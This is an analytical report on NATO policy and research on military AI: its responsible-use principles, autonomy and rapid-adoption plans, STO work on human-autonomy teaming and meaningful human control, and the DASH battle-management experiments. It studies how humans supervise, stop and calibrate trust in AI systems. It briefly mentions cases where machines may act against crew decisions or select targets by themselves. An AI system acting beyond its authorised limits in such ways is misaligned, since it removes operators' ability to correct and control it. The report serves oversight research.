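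The phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction" is weak. An analyst who receives a message from a drone every ten minutes is interacting with it but isn't controlling it. The word "appropriate" also leaves each ally to decide how much interaction is needed. The British standard of context-appropriate involvement and the American standard of appropriate human judgment both fit the phrase, which is probably why every ally could accept it.

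The ability to stop a system is more concrete. Suppose the drone starts reporting school buses as missile carriers. The operators could disengage part of it by switching off the recognition software and watching the video themselves, or deactivate the whole drone by landing it. Either would satisfy the principle, but somebody has to notice the mistake first, and a false label looks just like a correct one. If the drone sends 30 reports an hour and an analyst takes 20 minutes to notice the fault, ten reports have already gone out. Switching off the drone does not recall those reports or any shell fired because of them, so a governable system would also need a way to warn everyone who received its reports.

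Jamming could also block the order to stop, so the drone would need a preset response, such as ceasing to report and flying home. In a multinational force, the people who notice a fault may be unable to fix it. The headquarters can ignore the drone's reports, but only the ally that operates the drone can land it. NATO's summary covers neither problem, though the full strategy or a technical annex might.

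The governability principle calls for people to be able to stop a machine, but none of the six principles requires a person to approve each attack. A weapon that chose its own targets could meet the governability principle if it had a working off switch and its owners considered the human-machine interaction appropriate, though the lawfulness principle might still rule out some uses.

### The autonomy plan

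Defence ministers endorsed the Autonomy Implementation Plan a year later. NATO's summary lists seven outcomes the alliance wanted, including regular exercises with autonomous systems, better security against attacks on them, and public trust. Two others directly concern how people and machines from different countries would work together.

One is a "shared understanding and characterisation of autonomous systems". The Phalanx gun shows why this is needed. The United States classed it as autonomous in automatic mode, but Britain in 2018 did not. If the commander of a mixed group of ships had ordered everyone to switch off their autonomous weapons, an American captain would have turned off the Phalanx, but a British captain might have left it running.

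The other is that allies should be able to deploy interoperable "systems of systems" and "effectively manage different levels of autonomy". A system of systems is a set of separate machines that work as one. For example, an Estonian ground robot might spot a vehicle and a British drone might go to look at it, with both reporting to a Dutch headquarters. Suppose civilians then enter the area, and the headquarters orders that every machine get approval before it moves. If the robot has two settings, manual and automatic, and the drone has five, someone must have worked out in advance which setting on each machine matches that order. Otherwise, the machines will carry it out differently.

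The summary doesn't define any levels or specify who may change them, and it sets no threshold for human control. The word "human" appears only inside "humanitarian law". It has a short section, "Green autonomy", on aligning autonomous systems with NATO's climate plan, but no section on how closely a person should supervise a weapon.

NATO promised to align with the UN guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. The summary mentions two of them, that humanitarian law applies fully and that the UN convention on conventional weapons is a suitable forum for the issue. It omits the principle that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, although the promise to align presumably covers it. The UN principles set no minimum level of human control either, so NATO could not have taken one from them.

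The full plan might contain a threshold, but there are two reasons to doubt it. NATO wanted the public to trust its use of autonomous systems, so it had an obvious reason to publish any firm rule about human control. The allies also decide by consensus, and their national standards already differed in 2022, which would have made a common threshold harder to agree on. These reasons are not conclusive, because a classified text could well include detailed limits for particular systems that would help an enemy if published.

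NATO's summary calls for trust in the technology, among the people who operate it and among the public. It warns that adversaries may use disinformation to create public distrust. That danger is real, but some distrust may be well founded. NATO's treatment of trust has a gap here, because people outside NATO have little information to judge by when the text that would reassure them is unpublished.

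### Teaming as an accountability problem

NATO leaders endorsed the revised AI strategy at the Washington summit in July 2024. Its public summary mentions human-machine teaming once, in paragraph 4, which lists "accountability in human-machine teaming" among the issues that "merit NATO's attention". Other issues on the list include a possible shortage of good public data for training models and the energy that large models consume.

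Robert Work had presented teaming as a way for the United States to regain its military lead, and the British ministry made it the default approach to adopting AI. In the public summary of its strategy, NATO chose to mention teaming only as a problem to resolve. The contrast would be weaker if the full strategy also discussed the benefits, and a single phrase in a list is thin evidence of what the alliance thinks.

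NATO's principles require "clear human responsibility" but do not explain how to divide it among the people involved. Suppose a language model drafts a commander's daily intelligence summary from 200 drone reports and leaves out the two that contradict the rest, and the commander makes the wrong decision based on the draft. The commander could not have known about the missing reports, the staff officer who checked the draft saw nothing odd in it, and the engineers never tested the model on this task. The British rules in JSP 936 go further than NATO's principles by requiring each project to record who is accountable for every agreed use.

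The rest of the summary is more positive about AI than the passage on accountability. Its first paragraph calls it "vital" for NATO to use generative AI, where applicable, "as soon as possible". Breaking Defense noted this optimism, but the summary also describes disinformation at greater length and in grimmer terms than its 2021 predecessor.

Of NATO's six AI principles, reliability is especially hard to apply to generative AI because it requires well-defined use cases. NATO kept all six principles in 2024, though it acknowledged that the newest models are "multi-purpose". A staff officer may use the same model to translate a document and to compare two plans of attack. A headquarters can approve and test a list of tasks, but a user can go beyond the list with a single new question.

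NATO responded mainly by planning more testing. In 2021 it said national test centres "could support" its work on AI. By 2024 it wanted an alliance-wide testing and evaluation system that "will utilize" the test centres linked to DIANA, its programme for start-ups and new technology. These centres would need to be able to judge whether an application is safe and consistent with the principles.

The revised strategy also treats the adoption of AI differently from its responsible use. NATO wanted "measurable steps" to integrate AI into allied forces, through commitments in its defence planning process, which sets targets for the forces that each member should provide. An ally that adopts AI slowly may therefore miss a target. For responsible use, NATO wanted a growing range of standards, templates and good practices, but it has not said that it will measure whether allies use the templates.

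### The Data and AI Review Board

Ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022, when they endorsed the autonomy plan, to make the six principles usable. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. NATO (2022) instructed the board to build trust, produce practical tools and give allies a place to exchange experience, without raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

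The board's main product was to be a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO described it as a *process* standard, meaning it would cover how a team works rather than set a score the finished system must reach. For the reconnaissance drone, an assessor might check that the developers had recorded where their training pictures came from, tested the software in the right conditions and named someone to deal with faults. The drone could pass even if it missed a third of the tanks, provided the team had measured the miss rate properly and told users about it. A process standard can apply to a translation tool as well as a drone, and it can stay usable as technology changes.

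The board started work on the standard at its first meeting, on 7 February 2023, and was due to finish it by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). In slides from May 2024, Nguyen describes the board's role and encourages staff to request assessments of AI applications, but doesn't list a finished standard. NATO still describes the board as the focal point for responsible AI in *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), a page last updated on 9 November 2026, but the last entry about the board's work in the page's long timeline is the February 2023 meeting. The board may have finished the standard and kept it internal, or produced other tools instead. There is no public sign that anyone has certified a system.

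Even after the board issued a finished standard, only NATO's own headquarters, commands and agencies would have to comply. Their project leaders are supposed to assess themselves periodically against the principles. Allies may use the tools "on a voluntary basis". The standard would therefore be compulsory if a NATO agency bought the drone's software, but optional if Poland or Portugal did. Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use* reports that Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu at an AI summit in London that the board provides guidance and "sets limits", but the board's founding summary supports only the guidance role for national forces.

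The allies committed in 2021 to ensuring that their AI follows the principles, so if one of them ignores that commitment, the others have grounds for complaint. The summaries mention no inspections, compulsory national reports or penalties. Most of the military equipment that might break the principles belongs to national forces, so in practice compliance depends on each country's own rules.

Allies also rely on each other's rules when they buy each other's weapons. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian research institute ICDS, argues that Europeans assumed American AI-enabled weapons would continue to meet the agreed principles, but that the second Trump administration, competing with China, has "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy. The United States has not renounced the principles, but a European ministry that buys American targeting software can no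 longer treat American policy as a guarantee and would need to do more of the checking itself.

### From The Hague to Ankara

At the Hague summit in June 2025, NATO leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which covers new technology, including AI. Its central goal is that allies should "in general" take no more than 24 months from identifying a need to getting a new product into their forces. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for innovation, told Euronews (2025) that the alliance was in "a tech race".

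Within the 24-month period, NATO (2025) allowed about three months for market research and 12 for testing and integration. If these steps ran one after another, about nine months would remain for funding, contracts and approvals. Twenty-four months is very fast for a defence ministry, though UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable* reported that a NATO official insisted it could be done. It is less fast for software, because a supplier that updates its recognition model every three months will release about four versions during the year of testing. Testers will have to decide how much to repeat for each version.

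The plan's "Embracing risk" section concerns "acquisition and procedural" risks, such as paying for a product that turns out to be useless. Accepting more of these risks does not mean accepting more danger to civilians, and the section also requires allies to follow international law and the Principles of Responsible Use. But the two kinds of risk are hard to keep separate in a busy procurement office, because an ethical review is also a procedure, and an official told to tolerate procedural risk may shorten the review.

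NATO also announced Innovation Badges for products that have passed tests and security checks. Buyers may well come to treat a badge as a sign that a product is trustworthy, which is what the Review Board's certificate was meant to be. In the plan, NATO does not say whether a product has to meet the six principles to earn a badge. If that were required, suppliers would have a commercial reason to comply, and the principles could have more practical effect than they have had so far.

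The next summit, in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, focused on quantity. Leaders endorsed an Innovation Scale-Up Package, in which NATO (2026) set out what products it needs and called on private investors to invest more in defence. The package also created the "NATO Engine", a network to match companies that have a new product with factories that can make it. The allies agreed to invest more than $40 billion in defences against drones over five years, according to NATO (2026). NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* adds that the allies are developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". Neither the declaration nor the package mentions responsible use.

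The omission from the declaration means little by itself, because the text is too short to cover most topics. *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026), a Dublin City University blog post, notes that the declaration has only six clauses, compared with nearly forty points in the 2024 Washington declaration. The package is longer, so the omission there means slightly more, but it is mainly about finance and factories, and it builds on the 2025 plan, which kept the principles.

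### Speed and responsible use

Speed was part of NATO's approach from the start. The 2021 strategy aimed to "accelerate and mainstream" AI, and ministers warned the Review Board about unnecessary barriers before it had met. The principles came first in 2021 and took up much of the summary, but they had only one sentence in the 2025 rapid adoption plan. In 2026 leaders endorsed deadlines, factories and billions of dollars without mentioning the principles. Speed has become the main public theme, although the allies have not withdrawn any of their commitments.

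Buying systems faster need not make them worse, because the time a ministry takes to buy a machine does not determine how long its operator has to make a decision. A drone bought in six months could still give its operator plenty of time to think. NATO's new test ranges in Finland and Latvia are also meant to allow more testing in realistic conditions, which would serve the principle of reliability.

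The $40 billion for counter-drone defences involves both kinds of speed. A swarm of drones, like the hypersonic missiles in the British policy, may leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Some of the new defences will therefore probably have to fire automatically, near towns and airports as well as bases. NATO's public texts on autonomy leave open how closely a person must supervise them.

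*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), an Atlantic Council report prepared with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, recommends that the alliance authorise commanders in advance to act in emergencies that leave too little time to consult. As with the British limits on time and area, people would make the decision before they knew what the attack looked like. The report also identifies people as the most vulnerable element of military AI, because they fall for deception, make biased judgements and lose skills that they hand over to machines. It therefore calls for continuous training in AI for commanders, operators and policymakers, and describes this knowledge as "an instrument of restraint".

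NATO would find it hard to write a stricter rule now. Any new text needs American agreement, and the US plan of July 2025, quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*, was for American forces to "aggressively adopt" AI. Because NATO decides by consensus, the United States also could not delete the six principles unless the other allies agreed. Most likely, the 2021 wording will stay as it is and each government will decide how much it requires.

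## NATO research on human-autonomy teaming and meaningful human control

NATO's political texts do not specify how closely a person must supervise a weapon. Scientists from allied countries have studied this question since the late 2010s through the alliance's Science and Technology Organization (STO). Their reports are not binding, but they give more practical detail than the public strategies.

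The STO has some staff and laboratories of its own, but much of its work is cooperative. Governments choose which projects to join and pay for their own scientists, according to NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025). Seven technical panels oversee the projects. The Human Factors and Medicine Panel studies the people in military systems, and its projects carry the letters HFM and a number.

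These groups give scientific advice, which an ally can adopt, adapt or ignore. NATO's chief scientist reviewed the STO's work on AI from 2010 to 2021, with "human-machine symbiosis" as one of seven areas. The review carried a disclaimer that it was not the official position of NATO or of any government. Researchers from the US Air Force even helped to develop "meaningful human control", a term that the US government rejects.

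### From supervising machines to working with them

In October 2018 the panel held a symposium, HFM-300, in Southsea, England. Its subject was "human-autonomy teaming", NATO researchers' term for two-way cooperation between people and autonomous systems. The symposium's opening line came from the UK's concept note on human-machine teaming, published a few months earlier.

The NATO task group HFM-247 argued for human-autonomy teaming. Under ordinary supervision, an operator gives a machine a task, watches it and steps in when something looks wrong. The operator sees what the machine does but has to guess why. The machine receives no information about changes in the operator's priorities unless someone gives it a new order.

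Suppose the software guiding a reconnaissance drone proposes a new route. Under supervision, the operator sees the route on a map and accepts or rejects it. In a two-way arrangement, the software also reports that the route avoids a probable radar but adds eight minutes. The operator replies that the drone is expendable and the pictures are urgent, and the software plans again. The operator has supplied a fact about the mission's purpose that no sensor could have detected, without having to fly the drone.

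NASA, which studies the same problem in civil aviation, contributed to the group. A technical update from its researchers, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes automation that communicates in a more human, goal-directed way and shows the reasoning behind its recommendations. The researchers expected this to let people trust the automation as much as it deserved, so that they could focus their supervision on the functions that needed it.

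The full title of HFM-247's project included "dynamically adjustable collaboration". This resembles the variable autonomy in the UK's concept note, but in the note the commander or operator did most of the adjusting. In a two-way team, the machine can also propose a change, such as taking over two of an operator's four drones.

### Delegates and associates

Researchers in this field sort such teams into design patterns, which are reusable solutions to problems that keep coming up. Two patterns matter most.

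In *delegation*, the machine works for the person, who sets the goal and can withdraw the task. For example, a helicopter crew tells a drone to search a valley, and the drone works out how to fly the search and reports back.

An *associate* is a system that works beside the crew. It takes account of the mission's goal and monitors the crew as well as the enemy. If the crew has not reacted to a missile warning, the associate might first draw attention to it. If the crew is overloaded, it might offer to plan an escape route. Designers usually let it take over only when the crew cannot act in time.

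A single aircraft can combine an associate in the cockpit with several drones working as delegates. This is attractive because the associate can monitor the workload the drones create.

Delegation leaves the line of authority fairly clear, but an associate blurs it because the machine has to judge the crew to decide when they need help. It may mistake a pilot who is deliberately ignoring a false alarm for one who has missed a real one, and then interrupt at a bad moment or act against a correct decision. Designers have to settle beforehand whether the crew or the machine has the final say when they disagree. The 2018 UK note left a similar problem unsolved in its proposal for relieving overloaded operators.

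The experiments from this period give limited support to the case for teaming. In a NASA study by Summer Brandt and colleagues, participants monitored airline flights from a ground station, both with and without teaming features. They preferred the station with the features and reported that it reduced their workload, which is a good reason to keep developing such displays. But people can like a system that makes them less watchful, so the Air Force or the Army would also want to know whether the participants caught more of the automation's mistakes.

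Schulte (2021), in *Special Issue on Human-Autonomy Teaming in Military Contexts*, describes another experiment, in which Lyons and Wynne tested a questionnaire. Online participants read a short description of a new technology that had either many or few of the qualities of a teammate, then rated it on six scales, including benevolence, communication and interdependence. The scales proved a reliable measure of how much like a teammate the technology seemed. Axel Schulte belonged to HFM-247, though the experiment was not necessarily part of the group's work. The participants read about the technology but never worked with it, so the experiment did not show whether a machine that seems like a teammate helps a team to fight better.

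### Small boats and a definition

Other researchers in the panel started from the opposite worry, that people would lose control of AI. An exploratory team, HFM-ET-178, brought together the US Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, Britain's Dstl, the Dutch research organisation TNO, Germany's Fraunhofer institutes and the Swedish defence research agency FOI.

*Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control over AI based systems* (Van Diggelen, 2019) introduces the problem through the example of a possible swarm attack on a warship. Small vessels are approaching, some probably fishing boats and others probably fast attack craft, and a slow object in the air may be a drone. The crew have too much information to process in the time available, and the enemy may be trying to mislead them.

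A boat travelling at 40 knots covers five kilometres in about four minutes. If ten boats approach together and one officer considers them in turn, the officer has about 24 seconds for each. Van Diggelen set out two positions on this problem. People who think war has become too fast for humans see a case for letting the ship defend itself, while campaigners who want a human decision behind every attack point to the fishing boats. Both sides are right about part of the problem, but they concentrate on its last few seconds.

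Under the exploratory team's broader definition, people have meaningful control if they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI-based system and so bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not want, now or later.

Meaningful human control requires more than the governability principle in NATO's AI strategy. An off switch gives people influence, but they also need enough knowledge and time to use it. An officer who approves a strike after software has hidden every alternative lacks meaningful control because the choice was not informed. A sailor who understands the situation perfectly but has half a second to respond also lacks it.

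But the definition does not require a person to approve each attack. Before the warship enters a busy strait, the captain could restrict automatic fire to craft that are moving faster than any local fishing boat and have ignored two warnings. That may count as an informed choice made in time, if the captain has good information about the local boats. How the definition applies depends mostly on the words "informed" and "enough", which an engineer has to turn into numbers for each system.

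### Control as a design requirement

If the requirements for meaningful human control are expressed as numbers, control can be designed and tested, like the range of a radar. For a warship, a requirement might be that nine out of ten trained officers must spot a wrongly labelled fishing boat within 20 seconds, with ten vessels on the screen. If they cannot, telling them to be careful is not enough, and the designers have to change the display, add an officer or narrow what the ship may do by itself.

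Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues developed this approach in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, which presents methods for analysing, designing and evaluating control. The work was partly a response to a 2021 UN report, which suggested that a drone sent against militia members in Libya may have chosen its targets entirely by itself. The researchers wanted control to be a core aim in every phase of a project and treated it as something that several people exercise over a long period. Their case study was a team of soldiers and robots on a search-and-rescue task.

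Meaningful control also comes in degrees. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024) proposed five patterns for achieving it and argued that it varies with the setting and the abilities of the people and machines. The same warship could therefore be under meaningful control with an experienced crew in open water but not with a tired, half-trained crew near a harbour. A ministry cannot certify the ship once and assume every crew will have the same control over it.

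HFM-322, a workshop on meaningful human control, used scenarios. Discussing a scenario is a good way to find disagreements and gaps, because a lawyer and an engineer who both favour "human control" have to specify who should be able to stop what, and when. The results are still expert opinion, since a workshop does not test what a real crew would notice, such as a fishing boat.

The experts also come from fields that use words differently. Van Diggelen, Burken and Vince (2025), in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, tried to give philosophers, lawyers, officers and engineers a shared language with repertory grids, a technique from psychology. Researchers typically show a participant three items and ask how two are alike and differ from the third. Given a sea mine, a guided missile and a patrolling drone, one person might separate the mine because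 nobody chooses its victim, and another might separate the drone because somebody can call it back. The method identifies the features people have in mind when they talk about control, but it does not test whether those features keep a weapon under control.

### What HFM-330 concluded

The longest of these projects was HFM-330, a task group that worked for about four years. Its report is dated December 2025, and NATO released it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). Boardman and McNeish built on the group's work in their paper on human involvement throughout a system's life.

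The group concluded that meaningful human control is not a feature that engineers can add to a machine. It belongs to the whole arrangement of people, equipment and organisations, and somebody has to maintain it for as long as the system is in use. The NATO report distinguishes three dimensions of control:

- **When.** People can exercise control in real time or beforehand. An operator who aborts an attack is using real-time control, while a commander who limits the search area is using prior control.
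- **By whom.** One person may hold control, or several may share it.
- **What.** Control can be direct or indirect. Steering a robot is direct. Changing the rules or the surroundings in which it works would be a way of influencing it indirectly.

Much of the public argument about humans in and out of the loop concerns only one combination of these, in which a single person has direct control in real time. The wider scheme gives designers more options when that combination is impossible, but it also gives a ministry more ways to say that a weapon is under control. The test in the definition therefore still has to apply to the combination as a whole, because several people's poorly informed choices do not amount to an informed one.

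The group also divided AI into three generations. The first consists of planning, search and control algorithms, the second of deep learning, and the third of generative AI. The first is usually the easiest to check because an engineer can often trace why a route planner chose a road.

HFM-330 identified 17 potential methods for keeping control. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, they range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness (how well people understand what is going on around them) and training for organisations. A common way to measure situational awareness is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operators where everything was and what was about to happen. An ordinary questionnaire might not detect that an operator who feels in command is wrong about where things are.

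The group used a "holistic bowtie model" to show how the methods affect each other. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) set out a version of it in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*. Their version starts with one person and one machine and widens to include groups of systems, organisations, societies and the global environment. They wanted designers to keep both the small and the large scale in mind.

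The warship example shows why that could help. If a better display cut the time an officer needs per boat from 24 seconds to 12, control would improve at the level of one person and one machine. But the navy might then notice that its officers had spare time and give each of them two sectors to watch instead of one. The officers would be as rushed as before, and the navy would have used the gain to save staff. A test of the display alone would miss this. Someone using the map might think to look for such effects, but could not use it to predict how large they will be or which of the 17 methods would be the best use of a limited budget.

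The group found no universal solution. It recommended a human-centred design process that involves stakeholders from the early stages. It hoped that its 17 methods would become the basis for further research into practical solutions, so they are better understood as candidate safeguards than as tested ones.

### An armed robot in a tunnel

The first scenario in NATO's HFM-330 report involves an armed ground robot in a tunnel, where real-time control is hard because radio signals travel badly underground. The details below are invented to show how the three dimensions work together.

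An infantry company believes that enemy fighters are hiding in a tunnel under a town, and that civilians may be sheltering there too. Before sending in an armed robot, the commander decides that it may move and map the tunnel by itself but may fire only with the operator's approval. If it loses its link, it must make its gun safe and return to where it last had a signal. This is prior control, shared between the commander, who chose the rules, and the engineers, who made the robot able to follow them.

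For the first 50 metres the link is good. The operator watches the video and can stop the robot at any moment, so control is direct and in real time.

The software then labels a figure ahead as an armed man, with 85 per cent confidence. The operator sees a blurred shape holding something long. The operator could approve a shot now, but the choice would hardly be informed. The operator moves the robot two metres to the left for a better angle and uses its loudspeaker to order the figure to put the object down.

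If a weak signal delays the robot's video by three seconds, a person walking at 1.5 metres a second will have moved 4.5 metres by the time the operator sees them. An operator who approves a shot is then authorising the robot to fire into a scene they have not yet seen, and someone else may have stepped into it. The operator is still in the loop but no longer has meaningful control. They can recognise this only if the screen shows the delay, which is the responsibility of the display's designers. A careful designer might also prevent the robot from firing when the delay exceeds half a second.

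When the link fails, the robot makes its gun safe and backs up, as the commander's rule requires. The rule has a military drawback, since an enemy who works it out can make the robot retreat with a cheap jammer. The commander could instead have let the robot return fire. But a robot that hears a shot in an echoing tunnel may be wrong about where it came from, and nobody knew who was in the tunnel when the commander set the rule, so it would be difficult to call permission to return fire an informed choice about any particular person.

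Once the robot is out, the unit studies the recording and finds that the long object was a shovel. The engineers add pictures of people with tools to the training data, and the commander decides to send a radio relay next time. Both changes are forms of prior control over the robot's next mission.

### Relying on a machine and doubting it

Human-autonomy teaming and meaningful human control place conflicting demands on the operator. A team works because its members do not check everything the others do, and an operator who examines every report from a drone gains little from its autonomy. But an operator who has stopped checking will not notice when the drone needs overriding.

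The researchers propose calibrated trust, which means trusting a machine as much as it deserves in a given situation. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, note that trust helps to explain both reliance and compliance. Psychologists often use "reliance" for relaxing while a machine raises no alarm, and "compliance" for acting when it does. An operator who relies too much on the machine can miss an attack boat it failed to flag, and one who complies too readily can sink a fishing boat after a false alarm.

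Suppose the warship's software labels 1,000 vessels, 800 in open water and 200 near the coast. It is right 95 per cent of the time in open water and 70 per cent of the time near the coast, so it makes 40 mistakes in open water and 60 near the coast, and is right 90 per cent of the time overall. An officer whose trust is calibrated only to that average will trust the software slightly too little in open water and far too much near the coast.

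Suppose that the officer has time to check 200 labels, and that a check always reveals a mistake if there is one. Checking at random would find about 20 of the 100 mistakes. Checking all the coastal labels would take the same number of checks and find 60, three times as many. This is what NASA's researchers meant by aiming supervision where it is needed, and it removes much of the apparent conflict between cooperation and control.

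If officers never check labels in open water, though, the enemy can attack there, perhaps with boats disguised to fool the software. A navy could respond by checking 180 coastal labels and 20 random ones at sea. On average this would find 55 mistakes instead of 60, but if the error rate at sea jumped from 5 to 30 per cent, the officers would find about six mistakes in those 20 checks instead of one, and would know that something had changed.

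People learn how far to trust a machine partly by seeing it fail, so it is harder for them to calibrate their trust when failures are rare. Suppose a system has completed 300 trials without a dangerous mistake. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a record would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so the trials are just enough to make a rate above 1 per cent unlikely. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a dangerous mistake. No crew will see that many, and a software update may make the earlier trials irrelevant. Limits set in advance therefore protect against rare failures better than the crew's sense of the machine's reliability.

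Chiou and Lee also argue that much of this research studied a person supervising a high-performing machine on a well-defined task, and that newer AI no longer fits that setting. An officer can learn that a radar is poor near the coast, but learning where a general-purpose assistant is weak is harder because its tasks keep changing. A good explanation of its reasoning may help, but a fluent explanation can also persuade an officer to accept a wrong answer.

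Even perfectly calibrated trust can leave nobody in control. The officer who knows that the coastal labels are unreliable needs time to check them, a second source to check them against, and permission to hold fire. Commanders and ministries determine whether the officer has these when they set crew size and the pace of operations. Participants in another STO symposium, HFM-377 on information warfare, worried about this pressure. NATO's published summary warns against human factors becoming "the first victim of speed (again)" and calls for robust ways of measuring meaningful human control.

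## Human-machine teaming in NATO command and on the eastern flank

Most officers in a NATO headquarters are more likely to work with software that sorts reports, drafts plans and ranks targets than to fly a drone or steer a robot. Since 2025 NATO has had both a study of how human-machine teams should work and a system, bought from an American company, that puts such teaming into daily use.

### A study of staff work

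*Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level* (Saylam, Bakx and colleagues, 2025) examines how to build teaming into Cross-Domain Command, NATO's concept for directing operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace together. The "operational level" is where a headquarters plans a campaign rather than a single strike. The Swedish defence research agency (FOI), the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) and the Command and Control Centre of Excellence (NATO C2COE) presented the study in Stockholm in November 2025. The two centres are multinational bodies that advise NATO, so the study is not alliance policy.

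Saylam and colleagues reviewed research and doctrine, interviewed experts from NATO C2COE, and examined two systems that armies already use in war: the American Project Maven and Ukraine's Delta, which gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. They also drew on aviation, where crews have worked with automation for decades. These methods are a reasonable way to collect advice, but they don't test whether a staff that follows it makes better decisions. The interviewees came from one of the institutions behind the study and may share its assumptions.

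The seven recommendations appear in an account of a later workshop, NATO C2COE's *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level*. In plainer words, they are:

- Design the people, procedures and software as one system, instead of adding software to an old structure.
- Let roles, authority and the level of autonomy shift during an operation where appropriate.
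- Have people and machines learn from each other, with the machines picking up a staff's preferences.
- Teach staff enough about the whole system to challenge what it produces, which the researchers call "system literacy".
- Train in realistic conditions.
- Prevent "over-alignment", in which people and machines come to think alike, by using outside checks and varied scenarios.
- Keep practising the skills that machines have taken over.

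Some of this advice creates the problems that the rest is meant to solve. Suppose a commander likes to attack from the north, and the planning software learns this over 20 exercises and starts to list northern plans first. The commander sees those plans at the top and becomes more confident, although the ranking only reflects the commander's own habit. An outside check might mean giving the same problem to a second program that this commander has never used.

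If a machine takes over part of a task because staff are overloaded, investigators may also struggle to establish later who was responsible for the result. JAPCC's *Advancing Human–Machine Teaming* (2025) describes machines as "cognitive teammates" but also calls for technology to strengthen human expertise and accountability. A headquarters that shifts authority to machines while preserving accountability would have to log each change of authority as it happens.

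### "True teaming"

The researchers use "true teaming" to mean a relationship in which people interpret, adapt and remain in control while machines learn, communicate and adapt with them. They contrast this with automating existing tasks. Software that writes the morning briefing in two minutes saves time but doesn't change how the headquarters works. In a true team, an officer might tell the software that a bridge in its plan is about to close, and the software would revise the plan, warn that fuel is now the main problem and ask whether the deadline can move.

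True teaming makes NATO's reliability principle harder to meet, because software that adapts every week to the staff it works with soon differs from the version that testers approved. Such software would need repeated testing or strict limits on what it may learn.

The workshop took place in Rotterdam later in November 2025. Officers and researchers discussed what they could do "tomorrow" to get teaming working. *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026) presents the results. Participants wanted a change of culture, more training and wargames that include the new tools. They also suggested checking an AI system against historical cases, and teaching staff what information it has and how it got it. Some wanted to start at once and learn on the job.

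The workshop participants' most important proposal was to divide work by performance, giving each task to whichever does it better, human or machine. The UK's 2018 concept note had instead divided tasks by type, giving structured analysis to machines and ambiguous problems to people. Dividing work by performance lets a headquarters revise the division as AI improves. Those revisions could be uncomfortable, as one participant suggested by asking, "What is it exactly that humans can do better?"

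Dividing work by performance can also become self-confirming. If the software plans air missions slightly better than the staff, it gets the job. The staff stop practising, and two years later the gap is much larger, partly because their skills have declined. The study's advice on maintaining skills is meant to prevent this, but following it means paying for officers to practise work that a machine normally does.

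### The DASH experiments

A headquarters needs to measure people and machines on the same task before it can divide work between them by performance. The US Air Force tried this in three experiments in 2025, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. Each tested software for one step in battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight.

The June experiment covered the step of working out which actions against a threat are possible, permissible and desirable. Aerospace America reported that average decision time fell to a seventh of its previous length.

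In July the task was to match weapons to targets. Six company teams and one military team watched battle managers work without help, then spent two weeks building software for them. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, but was only about as accurate. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and the organisers thought one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

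Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If an officer spent ten seconds on each, reading the solutions to one problem would take 50 minutes. If 70 per cent were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. Nobody would read them all, so the software's ranking would determine which ones the officer saw.

British and Canadian operators joined the Americans for the third experiment, in September. The software now had to produce a *course of action*, a sequence of moves that achieves what the commander wants. A bomber might approach its target from several directions, for example, and each route needs different refuelling, surveillance and protection from air defences. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these initial results:

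| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Share judged viable and tactically valid | 48 per cent | 97 per cent for the best software |

This large difference is probably real for the problems in the experiment. But the table compares typical human performance with the best of several programs, which exaggerates the software's advantage. Suppose seven programs each produced a valid plan 90 per cent of the time, and judges looked at 30 plans from each. The chance that at least one program would get 29 or more right, and so score about 97 per cent or more, is roughly three in four. Choosing the best program could therefore add several points to the score, though it could not explain most of the 49-point gap.

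The human score, which implies that trained operators produced unworkable plans more than half the time, also needs explaining. The problems may have been unusually hard, the time may have been very short, or the judges may have counted rough drafts as finished options. Henley does not say who judged the plans or how many they assessed.

The published figures also show little about how teams perform, because they compare people with software. A commander needs to know how good the plan is after a person has worked on it, and how long that takes. One American participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. If a crew spent six minutes improving a draft produced in one minute, the whole job would take seven minutes instead of 19, a reduction of about 63 per cent rather than the advertised 90.

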